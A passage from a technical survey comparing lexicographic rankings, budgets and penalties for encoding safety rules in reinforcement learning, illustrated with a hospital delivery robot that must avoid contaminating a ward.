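This utility can break ties differently from the nested sets if the nested sets use the ordinary task reward. Suppose a steady route and a reckless route each break the rule in one run out of ten. The steady route earns 10 in every run, while the reckless route earns 200 in the runs that break the rule and nothing in the others. Their expected rewards are 10 and 20, so the nested sets choose the reckless route. The Safety First utility has second entries of 9 and 0, so it chooses the steady route. A designer can keep the tie-breaker from favouring violations that earn high reward by counting reward only from runs that stay safe.

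The axiom also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. If the hospital considers a contaminated operating theatre infinitely worse than a contaminated corridor, and a contaminated corridor infinitely worse than a late delivery, it needs three levels instead of two.

### From single outcomes to whole runs

A robot's run is a sequence of events, and its utility should build up step by step. To make this possible, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, if the hospital prefers one continuation of the run to another, it keeps that preference after any event, unless the event makes all continuations equally good, which effectively ends the run.

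The ward rule satisfies memorylessness only if each event includes the automaton's state, so that "enters ward while contaminated" is unsafe whatever happened before.

With memorylessness, the utility follows a recursion. If an ordinary event e with reward r(e) comes before a continuation τ with utility (u₁, u₂), the utility of the whole sequence is:

( u₁, (1 + u₁) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂ )

The first entry passes back unchanged. On average, 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, and each reward is weighted by this probability. The discount factor γ(e) can vary from event to event, but one more axiom makes it constant.

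For example, suppose the robot earns 5 for picking up supplies, then passes a corner where it breaks the rule with probability 0.1, and earns 10 for the delivery if it gets past. There is no discount. Working backwards:

| Point in the run | Utility from here on |
|---|---|
| After the corner, before the delivery | (0, 10) |
| Before the corner | 0.9 × (0, 10) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.1, 9) |
| Before the pick-up | (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 9) = (−0.1, 13.5) |

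The 13.5 is 0.9 times 15, the reward of a safe run. The ordinary expected return would be 14, because the robot would keep its 5 points for the pick-up even in runs where it later contaminated the ward.

In matrix form, the recursion multiplies the future utility by a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (r(e), γ(e)). Earlier work, including that of Skalse and colleagues, typically gives each objective only its own discount factor, which makes the matrix diagonal. The extra entry r(e) cancels the reward in runs that later become unsafe.

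### One policy for every starting state

Shakerinava and colleagues call an MDP with ranked rewards a lexicographic MDP. They prove that in a finite lexicographic MDP whose diagonal discount factors are all below 1, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always picks actions with the lexicographically highest Q-values. It follows that some deterministic, stationary policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, is optimal from every starting state.

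The proof handles the objectives one at a time, in order of rank. The first step is to compute the best attainable safety value of every action in every state and delete the actions that fall short of the best in their state. All policies that use only the remaining actions are equally good on safety. The remaining actions form an ordinary MDP with a single reward, which is known to have a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state. With more objectives, the deletion step is repeated. Although the nested sets are sets of whole policies, this procedure finds an optimal policy by deleting actions state by state.

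This theorem requires diagonal entries below 1, but the safety entry in the Safety First utility's matrix is exactly 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the case that motivated the paper.

The gap is harmless if every run ends. The theorem for ordinary MDPs, on which the proof relies, also holds without discounting when every policy reaches a terminal state with probability one. Skalse and colleagues also allow this condition in place of discounting in a convergence theorem for their learning algorithm. A robot meets the condition if its run ends at the ward door or after 500 steps. With a time limit, the best action can depend on the number of steps left, so the state must include that number.

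For a robot that never stops, the result still holds if the rule only forbids things and the task reward is discounted. Suppose the robot always chooses an action that keeps its lowest attainable risk of ever breaking the rule unchanged on average. This risk jumps to 1 when a violation occurs, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the initial risk. Any policy that uses only such actions therefore has the minimum risk, and the robot can choose among them by task reward, as before.

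A rule that requires something to happen is harder to rank above the reward. Suppose the robot must reach its charger at some point and earns one point for each step it waits, with γ = 0.9. Waiting one more step doesn't reduce its chance of charging later, so waiting and leaving now tie on the rule, and the reward favours waiting. A robot that reasons this way at every step never charges. No policy is optimal, because waiting 11 steps before charging beats waiting 10, and so on without end, while waiting forever breaks the rule.

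Discounting the safety entry would satisfy the theorem but change the rule. Suppose the robot passes the bins at step 5 on route X and at step 50 on route W. Both routes have a risk of 0.010, but with a safety discount of 0.99 the risks become about 0.0095 and 0.0061. The robot would take W and lose 15 points per run without making the ward any safer. It would even choose a route with a true risk of 0.011 at step 50 over X.

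### Where a budget breaks the axioms

In a CMDP, the best policy may depend on the starting state and may have to randomize. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this to the CMDP violating both the continuity and independence axioms, whereas a lexicographic MDP violates only continuity. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both violations in a small environment with two actions, and the four routes with d = 0.02 also show them.

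The budget also violates independence. Always taking W has a risk of 0.010, which is within the budget, while always taking Z has a risk of 0.050, which exceeds it, so W is better under the budget. Now suppose the robot takes X on 80% of runs and either W or Z on the rest. The mixture with W has a risk of 0.010 and earns 52. The mixture with Z has a risk of 0.018, which is within the budget, and earns 64, so it is now the better choice. The preference has reversed even though W and Z were both mixed with X in the same proportion. Under the ranking, the mixture with W is still better because its risk is lower.

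Continuity fails under the budget. The best mixture of Y and Z, which earns about 92.3 and uses the whole budget, is better than always taking Y, which is better than always taking Z. But no lottery between the best mixture and Z is exactly as good as Y. With no share of Z the lottery is better than Y, and with any share of Z, however small, it exceeds the budget and is worse than Y. Safety First has the same kind of jump, but at zero probability instead of at a risk of 0.02.

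The budget's violation of independence also explains why the robot's choice by the bins changed when half of its runs started from a risk-free depot. Those runs were the shared part of the mixture, and they left more of the budget for the others. A robot that ranks the safety rule above the task reward takes X at the bins however many runs start at the depot. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a result by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup that, in tree-shaped problems, even a slightly weaker form of independence guarantees a stationary policy that is optimal from every state.

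A budget can also be seen as a ranking. Blume and colleagues note that a lexicographic order can represent any preference that depends on whether a constraint is met. Here the first level checks whether the policy stays within the budget, and the second compares rewards. This ranking does not satisfy independence, because a mixture of a policy within the budget and one outside it may fall on either side. Ranking by risk does satisfy independence, because the risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the risks of its policies.

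### When the order fits

Shakerinava and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper contains no learning algorithm. They note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

Xue et al. (2025), in *Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, bound the regret for each ranked objective, meaning the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes so far. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Each objective's bound also has a factor that depends on its rank. This factor is 1 for the top objective, 1 + λ for the second and 1 + λ + λ² for the third, where λ measures the trade-off between conflicting objectives. A conflict between the safety rule and the task reward therefore weakens the guarantee for the task reward but not for the safety rule. These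 bounds assume that the agent's linear model of the environment is accurate. If it isn't, an extra term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the average shortfall is no longer guaranteed to shrink to zero.

Lexicographic order suits only objectives that can't trade off against each other, as Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge. The hospital can use the continuity axiom to test any particular rule, by asking what chance of breaking it the staff would accept in return for more deliveries. If they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a scuffed wall to get a full load instead of a half load, a single reward can express that tradeoff. If they would refuse any chance of contaminating the ward, however small, for any number of deliveries, lexicographic order can express that preference but no single reward can.

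## Choosing between a budget and a ranking

A hospital that refuses any avoidable chance of contaminating the ward can still write its rule as a budget if it knows R\* and sets d to that value. No policy has a risk below R\*, so the policies within the budget are those with a risk of exactly R\*, which make up Π₁ in the ranking. Under both formulations, the robot then follows the policy in that set with the highest expected reward. For the four routes, R\* is 0.010. With d = 0.010 the robot can use only W and X, and it gets the highest expected reward by always taking X, as it does under the ranking.

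If some policy is perfectly safe, R\* is zero and so is the matching budget. In the path-planning example of Shakerinava and colleagues, a risk limit of zero and the ranking lead to the same detour around the unsafe region.

A planner with a model of the environment can use this equivalence to solve ranked problems. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the standard procedure, called the preemptive scheme. The planner minimises the highest-ranked cost alone and records the minimum. It then minimises the next cost while holding the first at that minimum, and continues down the list. Each step is a constrained problem, but the planner computes the budgets, so the designer does not have to choose them. Every step adds a constraint, so long lists take a lot of computation to solve.

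### Why the matching budget is hard to use

A learning agent has only an estimate of R\*. Suppose the hospital estimates it by counting contaminations over 5,000 runs on route X. The standard error is about 0.0014, so the estimate could easily be 0.0086 or 0.0114. No policy qualifies if d is set to 0.0086, while setting it to 0.0114 makes the robot take Y on about 99% of runs and Z on the rest.

Training is difficult even with the exact value, because at d = R\* no policy lies strictly inside the budget and Slater's condition fails. Under the price rule with η = 1,000 and a starting λ of 250, the robot first picks Z, which exceeds the budget by 0.040, so λ rises to 290. The robot then picks Y, which exceeds the budget by only 0.001, so λ rises by 1 per round. λ needs about 34,700 more rounds to reach 35,000, where the robot switches to X. One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms loosens the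 constraint slightly, so that some policy lies strictly inside it, and shrinks this tolerance during training.

A budget of zero has the same problem, because no risk is below zero. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tested two constrained algorithms on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards. They set the cost limit to zero, the best value they had found, and reported that earlier methods still often broke the rule.

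### Budgets above and below the minimum

When d is above R\*, the robot may take avoidable risks. At d = 0.02, 10 of its 20 violations per thousand runs are avoidable. A budget puts safety first up to its limit, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out, but only reward decides between two policies within the limit.

A budget that matched R\* when the hospital set it can also stop matching if the risks change. Suppose d is 0.010 and the hospital moves some bins, halving every risk. The robot then takes Y on 77% of runs and Z on 23%, which brings its risk back up to 0.010. The hospital gets more deliveries but no fewer contaminations. Under the ranking, the robot stays on X and contaminations halve. If the corner instead becomes more crowded and every risk doubles, no policy meets the budget of 0.010, but the ranking still gives X.

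*Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) proves that a ranked problem has an optimal policy under two conditions. Some policy must be certain to reach the goal, and any policy that might never reach it must have an infinite top-ranked cost. A policy that is optimal for the objectives so far also satisfies every constraint in the next step, so every step has a solution. A safety cost usually fails the second condition, since a robot that stands still forever breaks no rule and its cost stays finite. A time limit solves this by ending every run.

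Training on an impossible budget gives no visible sign of failure. With d = 0.005, the robot settles on X once λ passes 35,000. But λ keeps rising, as *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) shows for constraints that no policy can meet. The agent's risk estimates are never exact, and at λ = 1,000,000, an error of 0.00002 in the estimated risk of W or X moves that route's score by 20 points. The two routes are only 15 points apart, so the robot may end up on W.

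### Rules that conflict with one another

Suppose the hospital adds a second rule, that the robot must not block the fire door. The hospital sets a limit of 0.010 for contamination and 0.005 for blocking the door.

| Route | Chance of contamination | Chance of blocking the door | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.010 | 0.020 | 40 |
| X | 0.010 | 0.030 | 55 |
| Y | 0.011 | 0.030 | 90 |
| Z | 0.050 | 0 | 100 |

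Only W, X and their mixtures meet the contamination limit, and all of them block the door too often. The CMDP therefore has no solution, and it doesn't specify which rule the robot should give up first. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that CMDP methods cannot rank constraints by importance. They describe an earlier algorithm by Uchibe and Doya that, when constraints conflict, ignores the most violated ones until it can improve the rest. A robot trained this way would drop whichever rule it was breaking most, even if the hospital considered that rule the most important.

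Tercan and Prabhu rank the objectives and give all but the last a threshold, beyond which improvement no longer counts. They replace any value better than its threshold with the threshold itself, then compare policies lexicographically. With a contamination threshold of 0.010, policies with risks of 0.004 and 0.009 tie, and the next objective decides between them.

They also show how to reduce such a problem to a series of CMDPs. If some policy meets all the thresholds, the order among the rules makes no difference and a single CMDP is enough. Otherwise the designer must find the largest k for which the k most important rules can hold together. The simplest way is to check whether any policy meets the first threshold, then the first two, and so on until none does. With K objectives, this takes up to about K CMDPs. A binary search is faster and needs at most four checks for ten rules. It works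 because if the first five rules cannot hold together, neither can the first six.

By the definition of the order, the robot then comes as close to meeting the first rule it cannot fully meet as the higher rules allow. If contamination comes first, k is 1, and the robot always takes W, which has the lowest chance of blocking the door among the policies that meet the contamination limit. In a thousand runs, it contaminates the ward 10 times and blocks the door 20 times, and it earns 40 points per run. If the fire door comes first, the robot takes Z on three-quarters of runs and W on the rest. It then contaminates the ward 40 times and blocks the door 5 times, and it earns 85 points per run.

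Thresholds are useful even with a single rule. With a threshold of 0.02, the robot chooses the same mixture of Y and Z as under a budget of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.005, which no route can meet, it takes X, whereas a budget of 0.005 has no solution. A threshold of zero gives the strict ranking in any environment.

A similar procedure, from Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, works if the designer states a permitted loss from the best attainable value instead of a fixed level. The planner minimises the first cost, adds the permitted loss to the minimum, and uses the sum as the budget when it minimises the second cost. Solving each of these CMDPs as a linear programme requires computations over every state. Miura and colleagues built on the procedure by replacing the linear programme with a heuristic search that skips irrelevant states, and found that the search could reach an optimal policy faster.

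### How penalties compare

Shakerinava and colleagues also apply a penalty to their path-planning example, and it leads to the shorter path through the unsafe region. For the four routes, the result depends on the weight:

| Weight λ on risk | Route | Risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 256 | Z | 0.050 | 100 |
| About 256 to 35,000 | Y | 0.011 | 90 |
| Above 35,000 | X | 0.010 | 55 |

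The middle row can mislead a designer. If the hospital raises λ from 300 to 30,000, the robot still breaks the rule 11 times in a thousand runs. Raising λ to 36,000 would lower this to 10, but staff who stopped at 30,000 could easily conclude that 11 was the lowest rate possible.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a penalty that is large enough whatever the task rewards are. Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest reward per step. The diameter D is the longest time, in expected steps, that any policy takes to end a run. The controllability K is the smallest difference between any two policies in their chance of ending safely. The reward for entering an unsafe state must then be below both r_min and

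(r_min − r_max) · D / K

In the paper's smallest example, the agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. With no randomness, K is 1 and D is 2, so the penalty must exceed 2. With a smaller penalty, the agent heads for the unsafe state because it is closer.

The formula doesn't cover the four routes, because the theorem requires K to be positive and K is zero when W and X are equally safe. Yet a ranking uses the reward only to choose between equally safe policies. The bound Δ/δ, which uses the smallest non-zero difference in risk, does apply. It gives 60/0.001 = 60,000, more than the 35,000 that the robot needs.

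Computing D and K also requires knowledge of every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has seen. The estimate assumes that an action's result is never random, and the penalty grows when accidents lower the agent's values. In their tests on a small grid with a lava square, low penalties led to more failures and high penalties slowed learning.

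Penalties are more reliable where the agent can avoid failure altogether. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in deterministic systems, any large enough finite penalty makes the optimal controller the best of the safe ones, from any starting point where failure is avoidable. In such systems, a ranking, a zero budget and a sufficient penalty all have the same optimum. However, the designer often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty.

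Weights can also reproduce a ranking if all costs are whole numbers, as *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) explains. If a run can never earn more than 999 points, a weight of 1,000 per violation makes one violation outweigh any possible gain. This works for comparing single runs but not policies that involve chance, because their risks are probabilities, which can differ by any amount, however small.

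### The objection from tiny differences in risk

The ranking gives up 35 points per run to reduce risk by 0.001, and it would give up the same 35 points to reduce it by 0.000001. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk in exchange for a large saving in cost.

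The objection is most serious where almost every action changes the risk a little. If a car's chance of a crash falls with every reduction in speed, a car trained to rank avoiding crashes above progress stays parked, and its reward for progress never affects its behavior. Long lists of objectives cause the same problem. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that each level severely restricts the policies left for the next, so a strict order does not scale to many conflicting objectives.

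Errors in learning create further differences. If an estimation error puts the risk of W at 0.00998 and that of X at 0.01003, the robot takes W and loses 15 points. Even the real difference in risk between X and Y is hard to detect, since the hospital would need more than 80,000 runs on each route to separate them by two standard errors.

Ties are common in many other environments. In most of the building, the robot is far from the bins, and turning left or right does not change the lowest risk it can still reach, so the reward determines which way it turns. Ties also occur when the robot can obey a rule with certainty, because all policies that never break the rule have zero risk.

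Philosophers have made the same objection to moral theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that such theories may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when outcomes are uncertain. If the hospital's rule covers only certain contaminations, it never applies, because no route makes contamination certain. If it covers any chance of contamination, the robot gives up Y. If the hospital instead ignores any rise in risk below 0.0015, each delivery on Y is acceptable, since it adds only 0.001 to the risk of taking X, but two deliveries together add 0.002, which exceeds the threshold.

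The alternatives also have drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive properties. It may be timid, and pass up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. It may be reckless, and risk arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. The safety ranking is timid, while an agent that maximises one expected reward with no upper limit is reckless instead.

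### Replies to the objection

Some rules are meant to work this way. If the hospital would turn down any number of extra deliveries to prevent one avoidable contamination in a thousand runs, then it wants to give up Y, even though doing so loses 35 points. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest similar applications in AI control, such as keeping a system inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

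If following the rule seems to give up too much reward, the designer can narrow it. Suppose the extra contacts on Y all involve sealed bins, which carry no infection. If the automaton's "waste" symbol covers only open bins, X and Y tie on risk and the robot takes Y for its higher reward. The designer can also replace a rule about results with a rule about conduct, such as "pass the bins at walking pace". The robot can always obey this rule, so it chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that comply. But contaminations that happen at walking pace no longer count as violations.

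The order can also depend on the state. Wray and colleagues let the designer divide the states into groups, each with its own order. Their example is a car that can drive itself only on some roads. When the driver is tired, the car puts using those roads first and accepts no loss on that objective. When the driver is alert, it puts travel time first, perhaps accepting a small delay to use more of the self-driving roads. The hospital could rank avoiding contamination first in the wing with the wards and deliveries first in the storage wing. The boundary needs care because, if the bins are in the storage wing, the robot may already be contaminated when it reaches the wards, and it can then only turn back without delivering.

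Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, criticise this model for offering no principled way to draw the groups, especially when one stretch of road belongs to several. They also point out that the priority orders for different areas can conflict. In the storage wing, the robot might take the shortest route to the ward, past the bins. On entering the ward wing, it might turn back to take a safer route through the storage wing, repeating this for ever.

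Their solution is to rank the areas too. The algorithm computes a policy for each area using that area's order, joins the policies and checks whether the agent can still reach its goal from every state. If it can't, the algorithm recomputes the policies for the lowest-ranked areas while holding the others fixed, and includes higher-ranked areas only if the conflict remains. It always finds a policy without such loops if one exists.

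A designer can also treat nearly equal risks as equal, though this means choosing a number again. For a particular rule, the choice depends mostly on what the staff would accept and on how the risk behaves in the environment:

| Kind of rule | Example | Formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority has accepted a rate of violations | At most 20 contaminations per thousand deliveries | Budget at that rate |
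| No avoidable violation is acceptable, and the lowest possible risk is unknown | Contaminating the ward | Ranking |
| The agent can obey with certainty | Passing the bins at walking pace | Ranking or a zero budget, which have the same optimum |
| Staff would trade violations for more of the task | Scuffing a wall | Penalty |
| Several rules may conflict | Contamination and the fire door | Ranking with a threshold for each rule |
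| The priority differs from place to place | Wards and storage | Ranking that depends on the state |
| Almost every action changes the risk slightly | A car's speed and its chance of a crash | Budget, a narrower rule, or a ranking with a tolerance |

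## Training an agent on ranked objectives

The hospital can read each route's risk and reward from a table, but a robot that learns by driving must estimate both and apply the ranking while its estimates are still wrong. Algorithms for this fall into two groups. Value-based methods estimate how good each action is for each objective and discard the actions that fall short on the higher-ranked ones. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly and limit each adjustment so that gains in task reward don't undo progress on the rule.

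### Filtering the actions

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced the value-based design in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). Skalse and colleagues later generalised it and proved that it converges. The agent keeps one Q-function per objective. For the ward robot, Q₁(s, a) is the negative of the expected total cost, so that higher is better for both objectives, and Q₂(s, a) is the expected task reward. In each state, the agent chooses as follows:

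1. With a small probability, it takes any action at random, in order to explore.
2. Otherwise it finds the highest Q₁ and keeps every action within a tolerance τ of it.
3. Among those actions it finds the highest Q₂ and again keeps every action within τ.
4. It repeats this for any further objectives and picks at random from whatever is left.

Suppose the robot's estimates match the table and τ is 0.0005. The highest Q₁ is −0.010, which W and X share. Y has −0.011 and Z has −0.050, so both drop out. The robot then chooses X over W because X scores 55 and W scores 40.

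Learning differs from ordinary Q-learning in one place. After a step from s to s′ with reward rᵢ on objective i, the agent moves its estimate Qᵢ(s, a) a little way towards

rᵢ + γᵢ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers only the actions a′ that survive the filters for the objectives above i. For Q₁ there is nothing above, so the robot learns its safety estimates as if the task reward did not exist.

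The restriction matters whenever one choice leads to another. Suppose the robot at the lift can go to the junction where the four routes begin, or serve a second ward where the lowest attainable risk is also 0.010 and a delivery earns 70. With an unrestricted maximum, the junction's value would be 100, the reward of Z, which the robot will never take, so the robot would go there and then earn 55 on X. With the restricted maximum, the junction's value is 55, so the robot serves the second ward and earns 70.

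A planner that knows the transition probabilities can apply the same filters without trial and error. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this when the top-ranked cost is that of the worst single step in a run, such as the hardest collision. The planner has to add the worst cost so far to the state, because a lighter collision after a heavier one doesn't change the top-ranked cost.

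### When the filtered method converges

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The states and actions are finite in number.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to reach a terminal state.
- For every action in every state, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
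- The tolerance is above zero and below the smallest difference between the values of two actions in the same state, on any objective.

The proof takes the objectives in order of priority. Q₁ does not depend on the others, so it converges as in ordinary Q-learning. Eventually its errors are small enough that the filter keeps exactly the right actions. From then on, Q₂ learns as it would in an MDP that contains only those actions, and the same argument applies to Q₃.

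Read literally, the fifth condition excludes exact ties, because tied actions differ by zero and a positive tolerance can't be smaller than that. But W and X tie on risk, and without ties the task reward would have no effect. The proof still works if the tolerance is below the smallest non-zero difference, which is 0.001 for the risks of the four routes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the designer usually can't know this number in advance.

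Setting the tolerance to zero turns the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues into the 1998 one, but it doesn't solve the problem, because estimation errors would then break the tie between W and X. With τ = 0.0005, the first filter will always sort the routes correctly if every risk estimate is off by less than 0.00025. If the robot estimates risk by counting violations, it needs about 160,000 runs on each route to reduce the standard error to 0.00025.

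The designer can also let the tolerance shrink during training, or set it as a percentage of the best value when the scale of an objective is unknown. But if the tolerance shrinks faster than the errors, the filter may wrongly discard W or X for good. A tolerance that is too large lets through less safe actions, and how much safety is lost depends on the discount factor.

The theorem does not cover how long training takes. In an experiment on randomly generated environments with 256 or 512 states and four actions, Skalse and colleagues found that the number of episodes until the agent's rewards settled grew more slowly than the number of objectives. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a sample complexity on the order of d²T⁴/ε² for the linear-model algorithm of Xue et al., where d is the number of features that describe the environment, T the length of a run and ε the permitted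 error. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as much data, and doubling the length of a run takes about sixteen times as much.

### Learning the limit during training

The filter has to compare every available action, so it suits a robot that picks one of four routes but not one that sets a steering angle. Policy-gradient methods don't need to make this comparison. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and the gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to θ raises that objective fastest.

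In the policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues, the agent first raises the safety objective K₁(θ) until it stops improving and records the value reached, k₁. It then solves a second problem:

maximise K₂(θ), subject to K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ

This is the preemptive scheme that planners use, except that training produces the limit and a Lagrange multiplier enforces it. For the four routes, the first stage reduces the risk to 0.010, so k₁ is −0.010. With τ = 0.0005, the second stage is the CMDP with a budget of 0.0105, and its best policy splits the runs equally between X and Y. As τ shrinks, so does the share of Y, but τ has to stay above zero during learning to satisfy Slater's condition.

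Running the stages one after another can be slow, so the algorithm runs them together with different step sizes. The value estimates change fastest, followed by the safety objective, then the multiplier, and finally the task reward. Each step size shrinks towards zero relative to the next faster one, so the slower processes barely move while a faster one settles. The result is the same as if the stages had run in turn.

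In practice, each update follows a weighted sum of the two gradients. If β₁ and β₂ are the step sizes for safety and reward, and λ is the multiplier, the safety gradient has weight β₁ + λβ₂ and the reward gradient has weight β₂. The weight of safety relative to reward is therefore λ + β₁/β₂, which grows without limit because β₂ shrinks faster than β₁. The method behaves like a penalty that keeps rising throughout training, so the designer doesn't have to choose its size.

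Skalse and colleagues prove that if an algorithm finds a local optimum with a single objective, its ranked version finds a local lexicographic optimum, and the same holds for global optima. Their global result for PPO assumes two-layer networks, and its error goes to zero only as the networks become infinitely wide.

A local optimum in the safety stage is more serious than one in the reward stage. If the robot gets stuck on Y, the recorded value is −0.011 and the second stage accepts a risk of 0.011. The multiplier then enforces too loose a limit, and the designer cannot tell from the training run that 0.010 was possible. A designer can guard against this by training several times on safety alone and comparing the lowest risk from each run.

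### How thresholded Q-learning fails

The 1998 algorithm can also apply thresholds by capping each stored Q-value at the threshold for its objective. Tercan and Prabhu show that this can fail even in a small maze.

The goal is two squares above the start, with a bad tile between them. The direct route takes two steps and crosses the tile, while a detour to the right takes four steps and avoids it. The agent's first objective is to reach the goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that. Its second is to avoid bad tiles, with a penalty of 5 points for each one. A designer who doesn't mind how long the trip takes wants the agent to take the detour.

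With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1, the action that enters the goal has a value of 1, an action one step earlier has a value of 0.9, and the first step of the detour has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Only the action that enters the goal reaches the threshold. At every earlier step, the agent is still trying to improve the first objective, so it ignores the second and walks over the bad tile.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help. With a threshold of 0.7, the algorithm stores the value of entering the goal as 0.7. The action before it then gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is again below the threshold. Without discounting, every action, including walking into a wall, has a value equal to the threshold, so the agent has no reason to enter the goal.

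Li and Czarnecki, who worked on simulated urban driving, replaced the threshold with a slack, accepting any action whose value is within δ of the best in that state. In the maze, δ must then meet two conflicting requirements. At the start, it must be at least 0.171 to allow the detour, which has a value of 0.729 compared with 0.9 for the direct route. Next to the goal, it must be below 0.1 to rule out wasting a step against the wall, which has a value of 0.9 compared with 1 for entering the goal. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that both requirements can hold only if γ is below about 0.62. Designers usually choose a γ close to 1, because with γ = 0.6 a reward ten steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its size.

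A longer maze has four rows of bad tiles, two with a high penalty and two with a slightly lower one, and going around any row takes two extra steps. A sensible agent might avoid only the worse rows. But action values rise as the agent nears the goal, so a single threshold or slack can't permit a detour in one part of the maze and forbid an identical detour in another. With γ = 0.9, the slack δ must be at least 0.171 to permit a detour at the last row, but below 0.139 to forbid one at the row before.

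The underlying error is that the filter applies the full allowance again in every state, although the designer meant it to cover the whole run. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with finding a related failure in objectives that accumulate during a run, as most safety costs do. Suppose the hospital accepts a total risk of 0.02, and the robot passes two corners. It can take a shortcut with a risk of 0.015 at the first and one with a risk of 0.010 at the second, and each corner also has a safe route. At the first corner, the shortcut is within the threshold because the robot could still take the safe route at the second. At the second corner, the shortcut is also within the threshold because the robot ignores the risk it has already run. If both shortcuts earn more reward than the safe routes, the robot takes both, and its total risk is about 0.025.

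Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the method by replacing the maximum in the update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, but the policy kept oscillating. They then gave the last objective a threshold as well and passed the choice back to the first objective. This worked only for carefully chosen pairs of thresholds. Another option is to add the reward collected so far to the state, much like adding the unspent budget.

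The filter of Skalse and colleagues avoids these failures by keeping its tolerance very small, but then it can only express a strict order. In the maze, a strict order also sends the agent over the bad tile, because discounting makes arriving earlier better on the first objective.

### Projecting the gradient

Policy gradient methods avoid this problem because they measure each objective over whole runs rather than state by state. Tercan and Prabhu's projection algorithm raises the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold. Once that objective reaches its threshold, the algorithm must raise the next one without lowering those ranked above it.

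Suppose a policy has two parameters, with a safety gradient of (0, 1) and a reward gradient of (1, −1). Raising the second parameter makes the robot safer, so following the reward gradient would lower safety. The closest direction that doesn't lower safety is the reward gradient's projection, (1, 0), along which reward still rises and safety has a slope of zero. Uchibe and Doya's algorithm used this kind of projection.

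Moving in a direction where safety has zero slope leaves safety unchanged only for infinitely small steps. If safety curves downwards like the top of a hill, any larger step in that direction reduces it. Tercan and Prabhu require every update to lean towards the safety gradient by at least an angle Δ, so the permitted directions form a cone around that gradient. With Δ = 10°, the closest permitted direction in the example is about (0.80, 0.14). Safety then rises with a slope of 0.14, while the slope of reward falls from 1 to 0.66. For smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, they prove that the satisfied objectives never get worse. The objectives of a neural network policy are generally not concave, so the proof does not cover a trained robot.

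The method was tested with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, on two maze tasks that thresholded Q-learning cannot solve. In the first, avoiding bad tiles took priority over saving time. Seven of ten training runs, each with a different random seed, found a policy with 90% success over 100 episodes. In the second, reaching the goal took priority over avoiding bad tiles, and only four of ten runs did so after 4,000 episodes of training. A designer would therefore have to train several agents and test each one.

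On a third benchmark, the agent was given a ranking of six nutrients and had to find the right fruit in a branching tree according to that ranking. Thresholded Q-learning and projection with Δ = 0 both failed. The cone method succeeded only with a suitable Δ.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without thresholds. At each update, its algorithm looks for the direction closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective among all directions that lower no objective to first order. Correcting the direction for one objective can make it lower another, so the algorithm uses Dykstra's method, which cycles through the objectives and keeps track of earlier corrections until the direction settles. With one goal region, this took 0.93 milliseconds per search, compared with 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers. With 100 goal regions, it was no longer faster.

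The second part of the method, subproblem exploration, decides which objectives to train. Before each update, the algorithm picks a random number N and considers only the top N objectives. If no update direction is useful for all of them, it drops the lowest-ranked one and tries again. The safety objectives therefore keep getting their own updates, even when the task reward conflicts with them.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on a flat map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent had to stay on the map, then avoid the obstacle, then reach the goal. The averages over ten seeds after a million steps were:

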